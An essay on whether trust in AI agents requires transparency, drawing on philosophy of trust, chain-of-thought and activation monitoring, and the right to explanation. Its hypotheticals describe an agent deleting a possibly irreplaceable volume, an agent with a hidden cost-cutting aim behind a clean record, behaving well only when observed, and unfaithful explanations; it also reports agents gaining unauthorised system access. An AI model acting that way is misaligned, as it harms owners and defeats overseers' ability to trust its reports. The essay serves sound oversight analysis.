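# Transparency as a Precondition for Trust in AI Systems: What Observation Can and Cannot Establish

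## What trust, transparency and observability mean

Transparency in AI means making information about a system, or the organisation behind it, available so that others can use it in decisions. Many people think nobody should trust an AI system without being able to see what it does and why. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, suggests that deploying more capable systems safely may require insight into how they reach decisions. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, similarly ties how much people can trust AI to the quality of oversight. Others disagree that trust requires transparency, some because they think a good test record is enough, some because they think transparency damages trust, and some because they think trust belongs to the people and institutions behind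 a machine and never to the machine.

### Agents, and one agent in particular

Most of the dispute now concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. A typical agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, train it further to follow instructions, then connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes text. When the text contains a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes again, until the task ends.

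A model of this kind usually writes out its working, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) compares this to the way people solve hard problems in steps. To produce the text, the model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers calculated along the way are the model's internal activations. Whoever runs the model can record them, but a person can't tell what they mean just by looking at them.

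Suppose a company rents its servers, databases and storage from a cloud provider and puts an agent in charge of the accounts. The agent can start and stop servers, change who has access to what, and delete anything the company no longer needs. The company has told it to keep everything running and the bill low. One night it deletes a storage volume that no program has opened for ninety days, and an engineer notices in the morning. The volume may have held nothing useful, or it may have held the only copy of last year's billing records.

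### Reliance and trust

The company relies on the agent, in that it acts on the expectation that the agent will perform. Whether it also trusts the agent depends on what trust adds to reliance. Much of the philosophical debate on that point goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which starts from the observation that people often keep relying on others they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, shoppers still buy food from the local shop, but they now count on the security guard to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, rather than on good will. Trust also exposes people to betrayal, which reliance alone does not. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability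 to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Katherine Hawley argued that what trust requires beyond reliance is commitment, not good will. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts her example of a shelf that gives way under a vase. The vase's owner can reasonably feel disappointed but not betrayed, because a shelf makes no commitments. The same applies to a colleague who habitually brings too much lunch and lets others eat the leftovers. If the colleague brings no extra food one day, the others are owed an apology only if the colleague had somehow undertaken to bring it.

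An AI agent fits awkwardly into either account. Karen Jones, also quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things that have wills. Jones accepted that artificial agents could be trusted, but gave firms and government bodies as examples.

The cloud agent does have discretion, as trusted people do. Baier describes trust as letting others take care of something one values, with some freedom to judge how. That freedom lets a trusted person hide harm or pass it off as an honest mistake. It also allows overreach, as when a babysitter decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. An agent told to keep the bill low, and free to judge what the company "no longer needs", exposes its owner to comparable risks whether or not it has anything that could be called a will. Trust here therefore means reliance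 that accepts vulnerability to another's choices and, on many accounts, also expects good will or commitment.

### When trust is warranted

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction for people, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes it for machines. The latter defines a contract as any explicit or implicit understanding of what a system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if they believe the system can keep it and accept vulnerability to the system's actions. Trust is not involved if the person perceives no risk.

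There can be many contracts, and each of the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency, could supply one. The cloud agent might keep the contract "hold the monthly bill under budget" but break "never delete the only copy of anything", so calling it trustworthy means little unless we say which contract we mean.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They test this by imagining the system becoming better or worse at keeping the contract and asking whether the trust would change. Their example is a user who trusts a system because its interface is polished. Projects with large budgets tend to produce both polished interfaces and accurate models, so the two often occur together, but that user would still trust the system if someone broke the model. Such trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails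 the user. They also propose measuring people's trust before and after handicapping or improving the model. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Philosophers more often frame the matter in terms of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which may rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is trustworthy. A person can be justified in trusting someone who turns out to be untrustworthy. The causal test helps explain what makes evidence good. Good evidence would have looked different if the system had been untrustworthy. A dashboard that stays green whatever the agent deletes is therefore not evidence of trustworthiness. Warranted trust is trust that rests on good evidence of trustworthiness.

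Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies or has a long history of correct diagnoses. Similarly, people can examine an AI system's reasoning or its behaviour. Examining its reasoning helps only if they understand the real process and it matches their idea of sound reasoning. Examining its behaviour helps only if the cases they examine are representative of future ones. Because the behavioural route exists, the definition of warranted trust leaves open whether anyone has to examine the system's internal workings.

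People misuse a system when they trust it more than its trustworthiness warrants, and they leave a good one unused when they trust it too little. The practical aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

### Transparency and opacity

The word "transparency" covers several practices, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes in *Transparency is Surveillance*. In the broad sense, transparency is any process by which an entity makes information about its own activities available for use in further decisions and actions. Nguyen also argues that transparency towards the public can damage expert work, but the distinctions are useful even to readers who disagree.

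One way to distinguish kinds of transparency is by purpose. Assessment transparency lets outsiders check on a process, for instance to measure its performance or look for corruption, while re-use transparency lets them borrow and adapt what they find. The firm that sells the cloud agent practises assessment transparency when it publishes test results and re-use transparency when it releases code for other programmers to build on. That code may be little help to a customer who wants to know whether the backups are safe.

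Transparency can also be aimed at different audiences. The seller might give a security auditor complete command logs, which is expert-aimed transparency, and give everyone else a one-page summary, which is public-aimed. Nguyen points out that people can use information in decisions only if they can understand it. An economist who puts raw spreadsheets on a public server has made them available in a minimal sense, but most of the public can't use them.

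Accountability, meaning the formal processes by which institutions evaluate failures and impose sanctions for them, is separate from transparency. The seller could publish all its logs of the night's deletion and suffer no consequence, and a court could make it pay for the lost records while those logs stayed sealed.

A developer might disclose a good deal about an agent. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues list goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool use, policies and outcomes. They distinguish what people need to know at the design stage from what they need to know while the agent runs and after it has finished.

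A system is opaque to an observer who cannot see its workings, or who can see them but cannot understand them. In 2016, Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine-learning algorithms to three sources, all of which apply to the cloud agent. The first is secrecy, since the seller may keep the agent's built-in instructions and training data to itself. The second is the observer's lack of skill, as when the finance director cannot make sense of a deletion log that the engineer reads easily. The third is the system's complexity, since neither the engineer nor the seller can read its activations unaided. A law can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but neither can overcome complexity. Interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, addresses this third source.

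### What there is to observe

People and organisations practise transparency, whereas observability is a property of the system itself. It is the degree to which an observer can infer the system's internal workings from its outputs, an idea that control engineers define exactly. A seller could open all its files and the agent might still be hard to observe, because nobody could infer its workings from them. Monitorability is a related term that covers more of the evidence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how far people can establish, from a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as they intended.

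UK AISI names four things to observe: an agent's external actions, its chain of thought, its internal activations and its communication with other agents. The developer's conduct is a fifth. Each would give the engineer different information about the deleted volume.

The account's log records the delete command, the time and the credentials the agent used, which is enough to establish what happened. Software that checked commands as they arrived might have held this one for a person to approve. But the log entry would be the same whether the deletion was housekeeping, an honest mistake or sabotage. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) therefore treat monitoring actions alone as a baseline, useful for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

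The chain of thought may supply the reason for the deletion. If it includes the false statement that a second copy of the volume exists in another data centre, the engineer can look for the out-of-date inventory behind the error. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, rates the chain of thought as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. It also reports that language models now commonly act as monitors, reviewing an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. The text's usefulness as evidence depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. The model could have written the line about a second copy but deleted the volume because of something else.

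Activations offer a check that does not depend on what the model writes. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small statistical classifier trained to detect whether the activations carry particular information. If a probe indicated that the model had registered the volume as the only copy, the reassuring line in the chain of thought would look much worse. Another probe might provide evidence about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which affects how much weight the agent's clean record in trial accounts deserves. Taylor and colleagues report that developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety is critical.

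Messages between agents can change which agent or decision appears to be at fault. Perhaps another agent, which tracks projects, had reported that the billing project was closed. The deletion then looks like a reasonable response to bad information, and the engineer should examine the other agent, or the decision to let the first agent act on its reports unchecked. Current systems exchange messages and store memories in text, but Taylor and colleagues warn that future ones might store memories in formats that people find harder to interpret. Other channels are also becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

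The developer's conduct is evidence about people. The engineer would want to know what sort of accounts the seller tested the agent on, who receives an alarm at night, and whether other customers have lost data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents under six headings, including safety and evaluation, but much can still go undisclosed. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), an article on the agents that AI developers use internally, reports that the public record identifies a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends, but none that would withdraw it. Such information cannot show why the volume disappeared, but it bears on whether the seller deserves trust. Even Jones would accept the word "trust" here, since the seller is a firm.

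### Three questions in one

The question "Does trust require transparency?" may be about whether people must see how an agent works before they feel able to trust it. Some plainly do not need to. The finance director may be content with a tidy dashboard, and Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

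The question may instead be about warrant. Could ten thousand correct deletions, say, be good evidence that the agent will spare the company's only backups, even if the company can't see the agent's reasoning or internal workings? Test results are information that someone has to release, so even this evidence requires a little transparency in Nguyen's broad sense. The disagreement is over whether anyone needs to see more than results.

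The evidence needed to justify trust may also depend on how serious a mistake would be. UK AISI notes that an agent's potential harm grows with its access and the stakes of its task. An agent that can only read the cloud bill can do little damage, so a good record may be enough. If an agent can delete all of a hospital's backups, a good record may not be enough, and somebody may also need to be able to see why the agent behaves as it does.

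## The view that trust in AI agents requires transparency

A hospital deciding whether an agent may delete its backups can ask the seller for a record of past deletions. People who think trust requires transparency hold that even a very long record leaves out what the hospital most needs to know, which is what the agent is trying to achieve. Their argument, at its strongest, has four premises:

1. Trust in an agent is warranted only by evidence about its aims.
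2. Good conduct fits many different aims, so a record of good conduct is weak evidence of good aims.
3. With people, shared psychology, reputation and legal liability make up for that weakness. With AI agents, these assurances are weak or absent.
4. The evidence that remains is what someone can learn by seeing how the agent reaches its decisions, and getting it takes transparency.

It follows that trust in an AI agent is warranted only if someone can see how the agent reaches its decisions.

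### Aims and conduct

An agent's aims, as the term is used here, are the outcomes it would keep steering towards if its circumstances changed. An agent can have aims without being conscious. They matter because the owner has left some decisions to the agent. Nobody can write a rule for every file the agent will come across, so what it does with a file that no rule covers depends on its aims and its competence.

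This argument applies only to work that nobody can fully check before it takes effect, which includes much of what people want agents for. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a separate program checks every step, a mathematician can accept the proof whatever the model's aims are, because they can rely on the checker instead of trusting the model.

Agents with different aims can have the same record of good behavior. Suppose two cloud agents have each deleted ten thousand storage volumes without a mistake. One aims to save money without losing anything the company needs. The other aims only to lower the bill, and has kept the files people use because restoring a deleted file costs more than storing it. Their logs look the same, but the second agent would delete a volume that is expensive to keep and that nobody will miss until next year's audit, while the first would keep it. More testing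 would reveal this difference only if the tests happened to include such a case, and there is a formal proof that behavior alone cannot establish an agent's aims.

AI researchers have long worried about opaque agents. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a recorded talk, Tomek Korbak recalls that ten years ago researchers expected agents to be neural networks that reasoned entirely in long lists of numbers. People could have supervised such agents only by watching what they did, with no insight into their goals, beliefs or plans. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that opacity makes it difficult to detect, predict and prevent deception or the pursuit of unintended goals.

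### Why the missing assurances matter most

People's good conduct is also compatible with many aims. A cashier who has never stolen may be honest, or may be waiting for a night when the camera is broken. If that possibility ruled out trust, nobody could trust a cashier. The argument therefore depends on the claim that AI agents lack the usual assurances, because only that claim explains why we should ask to see how an agent reaches its decisions when we don't ask this of a cashier. Someone who thinks a good enough test record warrants trust will reject the earlier premise about aims.

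Shared psychology is probably the hardest of the three assurances to replace. A shop owner judges a cashier partly by analogy with herself. She can assume that the cashier is much like her, and she knows roughly what tempts people, what shames them and how they behave when they are hiding something. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it writes as people do, and it may have picked up some human patterns of motivation as well. But a model trained to continue human text would show signs of friendliness or remorse whether or not anything like human psychology lay behind them. The analogy therefore gives some evidence about an agent, but much less than about a cashier.

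Reputation is more complicated because it serves as both a record and an incentive. As a record, an agent's reputation can be better than any employee's, since thousands of customers may use the same model and report what it does. But a record is evidence of conduct, so it has the same weakness the argument started from. It may also go out of date when the seller replaces the model. As an incentive, reputation works on people because it follows them and they lose by being found out. An agent has no such stake unless it cares about its future use, and that would give it a reason to behave well only where people could see it.

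Liability has a similar gap. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that existing law imposes duties on persons, so AI agents, like cows, have no legal duty to follow it. *Law-Following AI* adds that even animal protection laws place their duties on humans. A court can still make the seller of the cloud agent pay for lost records, which gives the seller a motive to build a careful agent but gives the agent no motive to be careful. A seller that cannot tell the two cost-cutting agents apart may also sell the wrong one in good faith.

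So the premise is partly true, and how true it is could change if legislators gave agents duties or psychologists learned which human regularities carry over to language models. The argument also works by elimination, so it depends on a complete list of alternatives, and this list leaves out upbringing. A shop owner knows little about the cashier's childhood, whereas a developer can keep a complete record of what went into an agent's training. That record is useful, but outsiders have it only if the developer releases it, which is already a kind of transparency. It also shows only what the developer was training for, and the agent may have learned something else.

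### Necessary, not sufficient

Even if trust requires transparency, transparency may not be enough for trust. The hospital might see exactly how an agent reaches its decisions and discover that it would sacrifice any backup to cut the bill. The managers would then have excellent evidence about the agent and good reason not to trust it. They might instead find that the agent means no harm but cannot read their inventory. They might also see a great deal but have no power to change any of it. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on governments' use of AI, cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's warning against confusing seeing inside a system with having the power to govern it.

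The conclusion also allows an auditor to examine the agent on the hospital's behalf, so not every patient, or even every manager, has to examine it. The hospital's trust would then depend partly on its evidence about the auditor.

The argument implies that if nobody can see how an agent reaches its decisions, trust in that agent is unwarranted, however well it performs and however much a business would lose by doing without it. This strictness matters because people may lose the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that safety experts fear the design of OpenAI's Astra model could bring that loss sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

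### An ideal case: programs that read each other

Game theory offers a case in which transparency does everything its supporters could ask. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied players who hand their decisions over to computer programs that can read one another. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. He pictures two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. With some convenient numbers, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

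| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two players play the game once and cannot see each other's reasoning, each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating. The usual assurances are missing, since the game has no second round in which a reputation could matter and no court to punish a defector.

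Now suppose that each player submits a program, and that a shared computer runs both. A program can treat the other program as a set of instructions and also as a file whose text it can compare with its own. Each player submits this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The computer compares the two texts, finds that they match, and both programs cooperate. Each player gets 3.

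Player 2 might hope to do better by submitting a different program, such as one that always defects. In the ordinary game, defecting against a cooperator earns 5, because the cooperator's choice stays the same whatever player 2 does. Here player 1's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it defects against any other program, and a player 2 program that always defects gets 1. No program can earn player 2 the 5, because it would have to defect while player 1's program cooperates, and an exact copy of player 1's program would cooperate too. A program that always cooperates would also fail the comparison, and would get 0. Switching programs therefore earns at most 1, compared with 3 for keeping the original, so neither player has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair of choices an equilibrium.

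Cooperation in a single game between strangers is a remarkable result, but it is not the only equilibrium. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching, so that pair is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proves a more general theorem: programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. In this game that minimum is 1. Suppose both players submit a longer program that has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate at random half the time, and that defects if the other player's text doesn't match. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Player 1 does worse than player 2, but would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Mutual reading can therefore make lopsided commitments credible as well as fair ones.

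The result also depends on two assumptions that real agents don't meet. One is that the code each player shows is the code that runs. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this by running the same file it compares. A customer who reads a seller's published code can't be sure that the seller's servers are running it. It is similarly uncertain whether an agent's chain of thought faithfully reflects its reasoning.

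The other assumption is that the reader understands the code. Tennenholtz's programs only compare two texts, which takes no understanding, and his players can easily understand the program they are reading because it is a copy of their own and only a couple of lines long. Relying on identical text makes the arrangement fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions will defect on each other, even though both were written to cooperate. Researchers have proposed sturdier programs, including one kind that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Such a program can deal with unfamiliar code, but only by working out what the code will do.

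It is hard to predict what an AI agent will do from its language model's file, which consists mostly of billions of numbers. Comparing two such files would establish whether two agents run on the same model, but not what either agent would do with the hospital's backups. Even a seller who published every number would meet only one of the two assumptions.

### Accountability

Transparency helps people predict what an AI agent will do. Even if they could predict this perfectly, they would still have two other reasons to want transparency, one of which concerns what happens after something has gone wrong.

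In *Suspicious Minds: Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI must not become harder to scrutinise as it becomes more capable. The article opens with a series of incidents from 2026 in which agents gained access to computer systems without permission.

The deleted billing records show how unmonitorable AI could undermine accountability. Courts and employers usually want to know both what happened and whether someone caused the harm on purpose, knowingly took a risk, failed to take reasonable care, or was simply unlucky. If the company told the agent to delete "anything old", the company is largely to blame. If the seller trained the agent to put low bills ahead of everything else, the seller is. If the agent acted on a false report from another firm's software, that firm may be to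 blame. The deletion log is the same in all three cases, so without some record of why the agent acted, each party can blame the others. The agent has no legal duties of its own.

One reply is that courts could impose strict liability, making the seller pay for every loss its agent causes, whatever the reason. The company would then recover its money without anyone examining the agent's reasoning. This works well where only money is at stake. It is less useful to an engineer who has to prevent the next deletion, and it does not suit penalties that depend on fault. For instance, it is hard to justify banning a firm from selling to hospitals if nobody can say whether the firm was careless.

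Transparency helps here only if it extends to whoever holds the evidence. The Knight Institute essay describes the records requests that followed the breakup of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which killed its crew of seven. NASA received dozens of requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the United States law that opens government records to the public. Because United Space Alliance, the contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle, was a private company, the law did not cover its records. Governments that buy AI tools face much the same problem, since vendors often keep control of the source code or protect it as a trade secret.

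### What decision-makers owe the people they judge

The other reason for requiring transparency is that AI systems affect people who never chose to deal with them. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, and fired some of them partly because of their scores. The model was complex and its details were proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

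Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that it could not. She compares the teachers with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. On the account of rights she adopts, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and it exists where the limit is necessary to protect an important and widespread interest without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which combines three abilities that Josef K. lacks: representing one's interests when an institution makes its rules, planning one's conduct to meet those rules, and holding decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly.

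None of this depends on prediction. Even if Kafka's court convicted only the guilty, a defendant would still have had no chance to learn and follow the rules, and no way to answer the charge.

Vredenburgh argues that to contest a decision, people need to know the rule behind it and the reasons for having that rule, and that evidence of unfair treatment is not an adequate substitute. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that fact alone. But most people who learned that they had scored "red" would not know what the score was supposed to measure, or whether it was sensible for an employer to use.

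Vredenburgh therefore thinks people are owed an account of rules and reasons, which need not describe the system's inner workings. Her example is an Australian government program that looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, the program would calculate an income of about $1,000 a fortnight for the whole year and treat benefits claimed during the months without pay as wrongly claimed. Anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake without reading the code.

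The right also applies only to institutions, public or private, that hold power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them. It therefore covers a family whose benefits an agent has stopped, but not a company that can replace its cloud agent with a competitor's. Human bureaucracies fall under it too, and they can be just as baffling as any algorithm. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the demand a more political basis, arguing that those who govern must do so in a way the public can know about and challenge, which opaque computer systems may make impossible.

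Other philosophers doubt there is such a right. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to get from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

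Vredenburgh's modest version of the right avoids part of Taylor's objection, because it requires only high-level rules. To find them in a complex system, she points to a technique in which programmers build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether it gives the same answers as the original on new cases. That seems workable for a program that scores loans, but much harder for an agent that reads a family's letters, searches several databases and then decides what to do, since there may be no short set of rules that matches its behaviour. On Vredenburgh's premises, an institution that cannot state its rules should not let such an agent decide. Judging by outcomes would catch a program that wrongly accuses thousands of people, but would do little to help one person show that the program was wrong about her.

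### Are people any less opaque?

One objection to this view is that we trust other people even though they are opaque too. Warwick Business School notes that a human brain has around 100 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them, and that none of us can inspect another person's brain.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, develop this into a charge of double standards. Judges and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions, but doing so doesn't necessarily reveal how they decided. Much of the process is hunch and first impression. A loan officer may approve a well-dressed applicant and reject an unshaven one, sincerely believing that the difference lay in their finances. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics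 of AI hold it to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022), in a digest for the British Psychological Society, reports a similar theory from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, that people object to unexplained algorithmic decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to an explanation, and they agree that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing the basis for it. But they object to demands to see the "innards" of a system. When people justify a decision to one another, they cite beliefs, goals and reasons, taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. A bank that tells an applicant it refused her loan because her debts are too high for her income has given the right kind of explanation, and a map of the loan officer's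 neurons would not improve it. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should provide explanations at the same level.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is sometimes justified. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down. In the language of beliefs and goals, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is accurate, but it leaves out what investigators needed to know, that the designers had let the system rely so heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can usually examine an algorithm's design more easily than a brain's, and can also change it. Since we choose how to build these systems, we are responsible for how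 they work in a way that we are not for one another's neurons. They treat this as a default that the benefits of a powerful but opaque system could override.

They also argue that some systems have no explanation in terms of beliefs and goals. For example, a network might detect dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers describing pixel colours, and one of the features it relies on might be x₁⁷ · 1/x₂³ · x₄ · ∛x₅. No belief about dogs corresponds to that formula. An engineer could build a simpler model that gives similar answers for reasons people understand, but those may not be the network's reasons. This is also a problem for Vredenburgh's proposal, which relies on such models.

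The appeal to design is weaker for today's agents than for aircraft. Engineers know the general layout of a language model very well, but they can't tell from this why the model deleted a particular volume. Unlike anyone studying a brain, however, they can record every activation, alter one, and run the same model on the same task a thousand times to see what changes. These abilities give some support to asking more of AI systems, depending on how much engineers can learn from such experiments.

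The argument from missing assurances is compatible with people being opaque. A shop owner cannot see inside a cashier's head, but on this argument she has other grounds for trusting the cashier, which she lacks for an agent. If so, the different standards for people and agents reflect a difference in evidence and are not arbitrary. Zerilli and colleagues make a stronger case about what institutions should have to tell the people they judge. Reasons in ordinary language are often enough for that purpose, and Vredenburgh's rule-based explanations are close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

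Language models have since made such reasons very easy to produce. An agent asked why it deleted a volume will answer as fluently as a loan officer would, and like the loan officer, it may invent the answer after the fact. If the company is contesting the deletion, it can check the stated reason against the inventory. But if the hospital wants to know what the agent will do with its backups next month, it needs to find out whether the stated reason is the one the agent acted on.

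## The view that tested reliability is enough

The hospital's managers might trust the agent on its record alone, without knowing its real reasons, if it has handled enough backups correctly in conditions enough like the hospital's own. Supporters of this view deny that only evidence about an agent's aims can warrant trust. They accept that AI systems are opaque, but think this matters much less than how often a system gets things right. They also warn that insisting on explanations may lead to worse systems.

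### The argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this view in 2019 for AI systems that diagnose disease. Critics had argued that doctors should not use a system that cannot justify its findings as a human consultant can, and some were willing to give up accuracy for a simpler model.

London replies that these critics expect medicine to work like structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the causes involved, but doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good evidence that patients got better, which London thinks was enough to justify prescribing the drugs.

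Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though researchers usually had some theory of why each would work. A convincing mechanism is therefore a reason to test a treatment, but doctors still need a trial to judge whether it works.

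London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" when a less accurate system means missed diagnoses. His argument allows explanations to supplement trials, but he objects to requiring them.

London's hardest case is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked people with asthma as lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London thinks the network was right about who would die given the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care. He therefore wants regulators to approve each system for particular decisions, much as they approve a drug for particular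 conditions, and to discourage any other use. A critic could answer that people are unlikely to guard against a pattern they haven't noticed, and that a readable model makes such patterns easier to notice.

London's rule is also stricter than it first appears. A system that looks for eye disease in photographs answers one question, and doctors can check its answers. The cloud agent, told to keep everything running and the bill low, must make an open-ended set of decisions. Under London's rule, it could delete only the kinds of file it had been tested on.

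### Computational reliabilism

London argues mainly from cases. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) offers a general theory of when people are justified in believing the result of a computation they cannot follow. The paper is about computer simulations, and Durán later extended the theory to machine learning.

The theory responds to a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. Durán and Formanek take these to be the steps that justify the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A programmer who understands her computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", so that program need not be opaque to her. She could not do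 the same for a large simulation, because the machine produces and discards steps too fast for her to see, and no human being would have time to check even a complete record of them.

A language model is essentially opaque by Humphreys's very demanding standard, since no one could check all the arithmetic behind a single answer. But an engineer who can't follow every multiplication might still learn why the model deleted a volume, so essential opacity does not rule out useful explanations.

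If justification required someone to check every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The person drinking the coffee doesn't have to know how the machine works. Under computational reliabilism, people are likewise justified in believing a computer system's output if the system is reliable, whether or not they can see how it produced that output.

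People still need some way to tell which systems are reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) calls the evidence for this "reliability indicators" and distinguishes types, which are general categories of indicator, from tokens, which are particular indicators within a category.

The first type is technical performance. One example is a comparison between an algorithm's forecast of how a disease will progress and the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. The second type is scientific practice, which covers how well a system incorporates expert knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches for new uses for drugs, draws on a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Durán counts the map as a reason to take the suggestion seriously.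 The third type is social, and includes debate and attempts to replicate results. After the baricitinib suggestion, other researchers warned that the drug might harm patients with weakened immune systems, and the original team accepted limits on its use.

Indicators can also count against a system. Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no independent safety mechanism to catch a software failure. An inspector could have learned all this without following the program step by step.

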